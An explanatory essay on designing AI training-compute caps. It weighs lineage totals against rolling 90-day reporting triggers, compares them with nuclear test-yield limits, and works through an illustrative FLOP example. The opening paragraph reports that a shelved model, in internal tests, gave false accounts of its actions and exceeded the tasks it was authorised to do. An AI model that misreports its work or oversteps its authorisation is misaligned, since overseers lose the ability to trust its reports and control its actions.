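Training done for a shelved model may be reused in later ones. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model sometimes gave a false account of its actions and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hopes to reuse Astra's base model, the version produced by pre-training before the later stages, for future GPT-6 models.

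OpenAI has not published how much compute any of this took, so these numbers are invented. In this example, the base model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the shelved version added 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Six months later, the company starts again from the base model and applies 5 × 10^25 FLOP of different reinforcement learning.

| What the rule adds up | Total for the new model |
|---|---|
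| Training within 90 days, or with gaps of up to 60 days | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The new model's lineage | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All of the company's work on either version | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

Both time rules leave out the base model, which is the largest part of the new model's training. The company total includes the abandoned reinforcement learning, although none of it changed the new model's weights. Only the lineage total matches the training that went into the new model. That total would need adjusting if OpenAI used the shelved version to generate training text for the new one.

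### Where the comparison with explosions breaks down

A nuclear explosion happens at one moment in one place, and nobody can add to it afterwards. AI developers save copies of a model's weights during training and can resume from any of them the next day or two years later, in the same building or on another continent. The developer therefore largely decides when a run starts and ends.

This alone would not rule out a time limit. Developers' logs record when each stage of training began and ended, and lawmakers could choose an arbitrary number of days, just as the negotiators chose 0.1 second for weapon tests.

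The more serious difference is that training can accumulate across separate stages. A government cannot test a 300-kiloton warhead by setting off two 150-kiloton explosions, however it spaces them. But a developer can train a model with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in two stages, one of 7 × 10^25 and one of 6 × 10^25, if the later stage starts from the weights of the earlier one. A pause of 30 days, or even a year, does not change those weights. A time limit that does little harm in the nuclear treaty would therefore let developers build the models that an AI cap prohibits.

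Nuclear tests also add up, because weapon designers learn from each one, but the yield cap was never meant to limit that kind of learning. An AI cap, by contrast, is meant to limit a total that builds up from one stage to the next.

An operation in reinforcement learning may also improve a model more or less than one in pre-training. A model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP across both stages could therefore be more or less capable than one trained with the same total in pre-training alone. This is a good reason to doubt training compute as a measure of danger, but it does not support a time limit, because reinforcement learning improves a model just as much after a pause.

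The comparison with nuclear tests works better for models that share no weights. Two models trained from scratch are separate products, like two explosions, and they count separately under a lineage rule however close together the developer trains them.

Nuclear tests and AI training are also similar in that outsiders can measure the total more easily than its parts. A distant seismometer records the combined signal of several explosions, and an outside observer of a data centre can at best estimate its total computing from its size and electricity use. Large sites are hard to hide, and Transformer describes tracking multi-gigawatt data centres as straightforward.

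A wait between explosions can make them easier to measure, but a wait between two stages of training does not help an inspector tell whether both used the same weights. A long pause may make this harder, because the inspector has to connect the new work with old records.

Any time limit for AI would also go out of date as computing capacity grows. The 0.1-second limit for nuclear tests still works because seismic waves travel through rock at the same speed as in 1990. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, almost ten times the figure for Atlanta in 2025. Lawmakers who chose a 90-day window because large models took about 90 days to train would soon have to revise it.

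### Time limits as a trigger for reports

A time limit works best for deciding who has to report, and the lineage total for deciding whether a model exceeds the cap. Two officials with the same logs will calculate the same rolling total for a company's last 90 days. To calculate a lineage total, they also have to agree on how to treat synthetic data, distillation and abandoned branches.

A rolling total is also easy to check. An inspector can calculate the most computing a site could have done in 90 days by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and by the number of seconds in that period. The inspector doesn't need access to the weights or the training code. Adding unrelated models together matters less here, because a company that passes the limit with a dozen small models only has to file a report.

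The reporting limit has to be lower than the cap. In the laboratory's example, no 90-day period contains 10^26 FLOP, so a limit at that level would never require a report. A limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in any 90 days would require one about 17 days into pre-training. The report could state which weights the training started from, how much computing had already gone into them and how much more the laboratory planned to add. When the reinforcement learning began, the regulator would know that 7 × 10^25 FLOP had already gone into the weights, and could stop the work after another 3 × 10^25, about 20 days later.

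A trigger of 2 × 10^25 FLOP per 90 days would catch every model that one company trains from scratch to 10^26 FLOP within 450 days. A company that stayed below the trigger in all five 90-day periods would use less than 10^26 FLOP in total.

A slower project could still avoid reporting. Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, reached about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak, according to Epoch AI. A training network of that size would perform just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP every 90 days and reach 10^26 after about 16 months without filing a report. A company that starts from another company's weights could also stay under the trigger, unless anyone who trains an already large model has to report the model's total FLOP, including earlier training.

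Time limits could also make a lineage cap less restrictive. Under a strict cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose model had already used 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP could hardly change it again, even to fix a security flaw. The treaty could permit small updates beyond the cap, for example up to 10^24 FLOP a year. That is one percent of the cap, so adding ten percent would take ten years.
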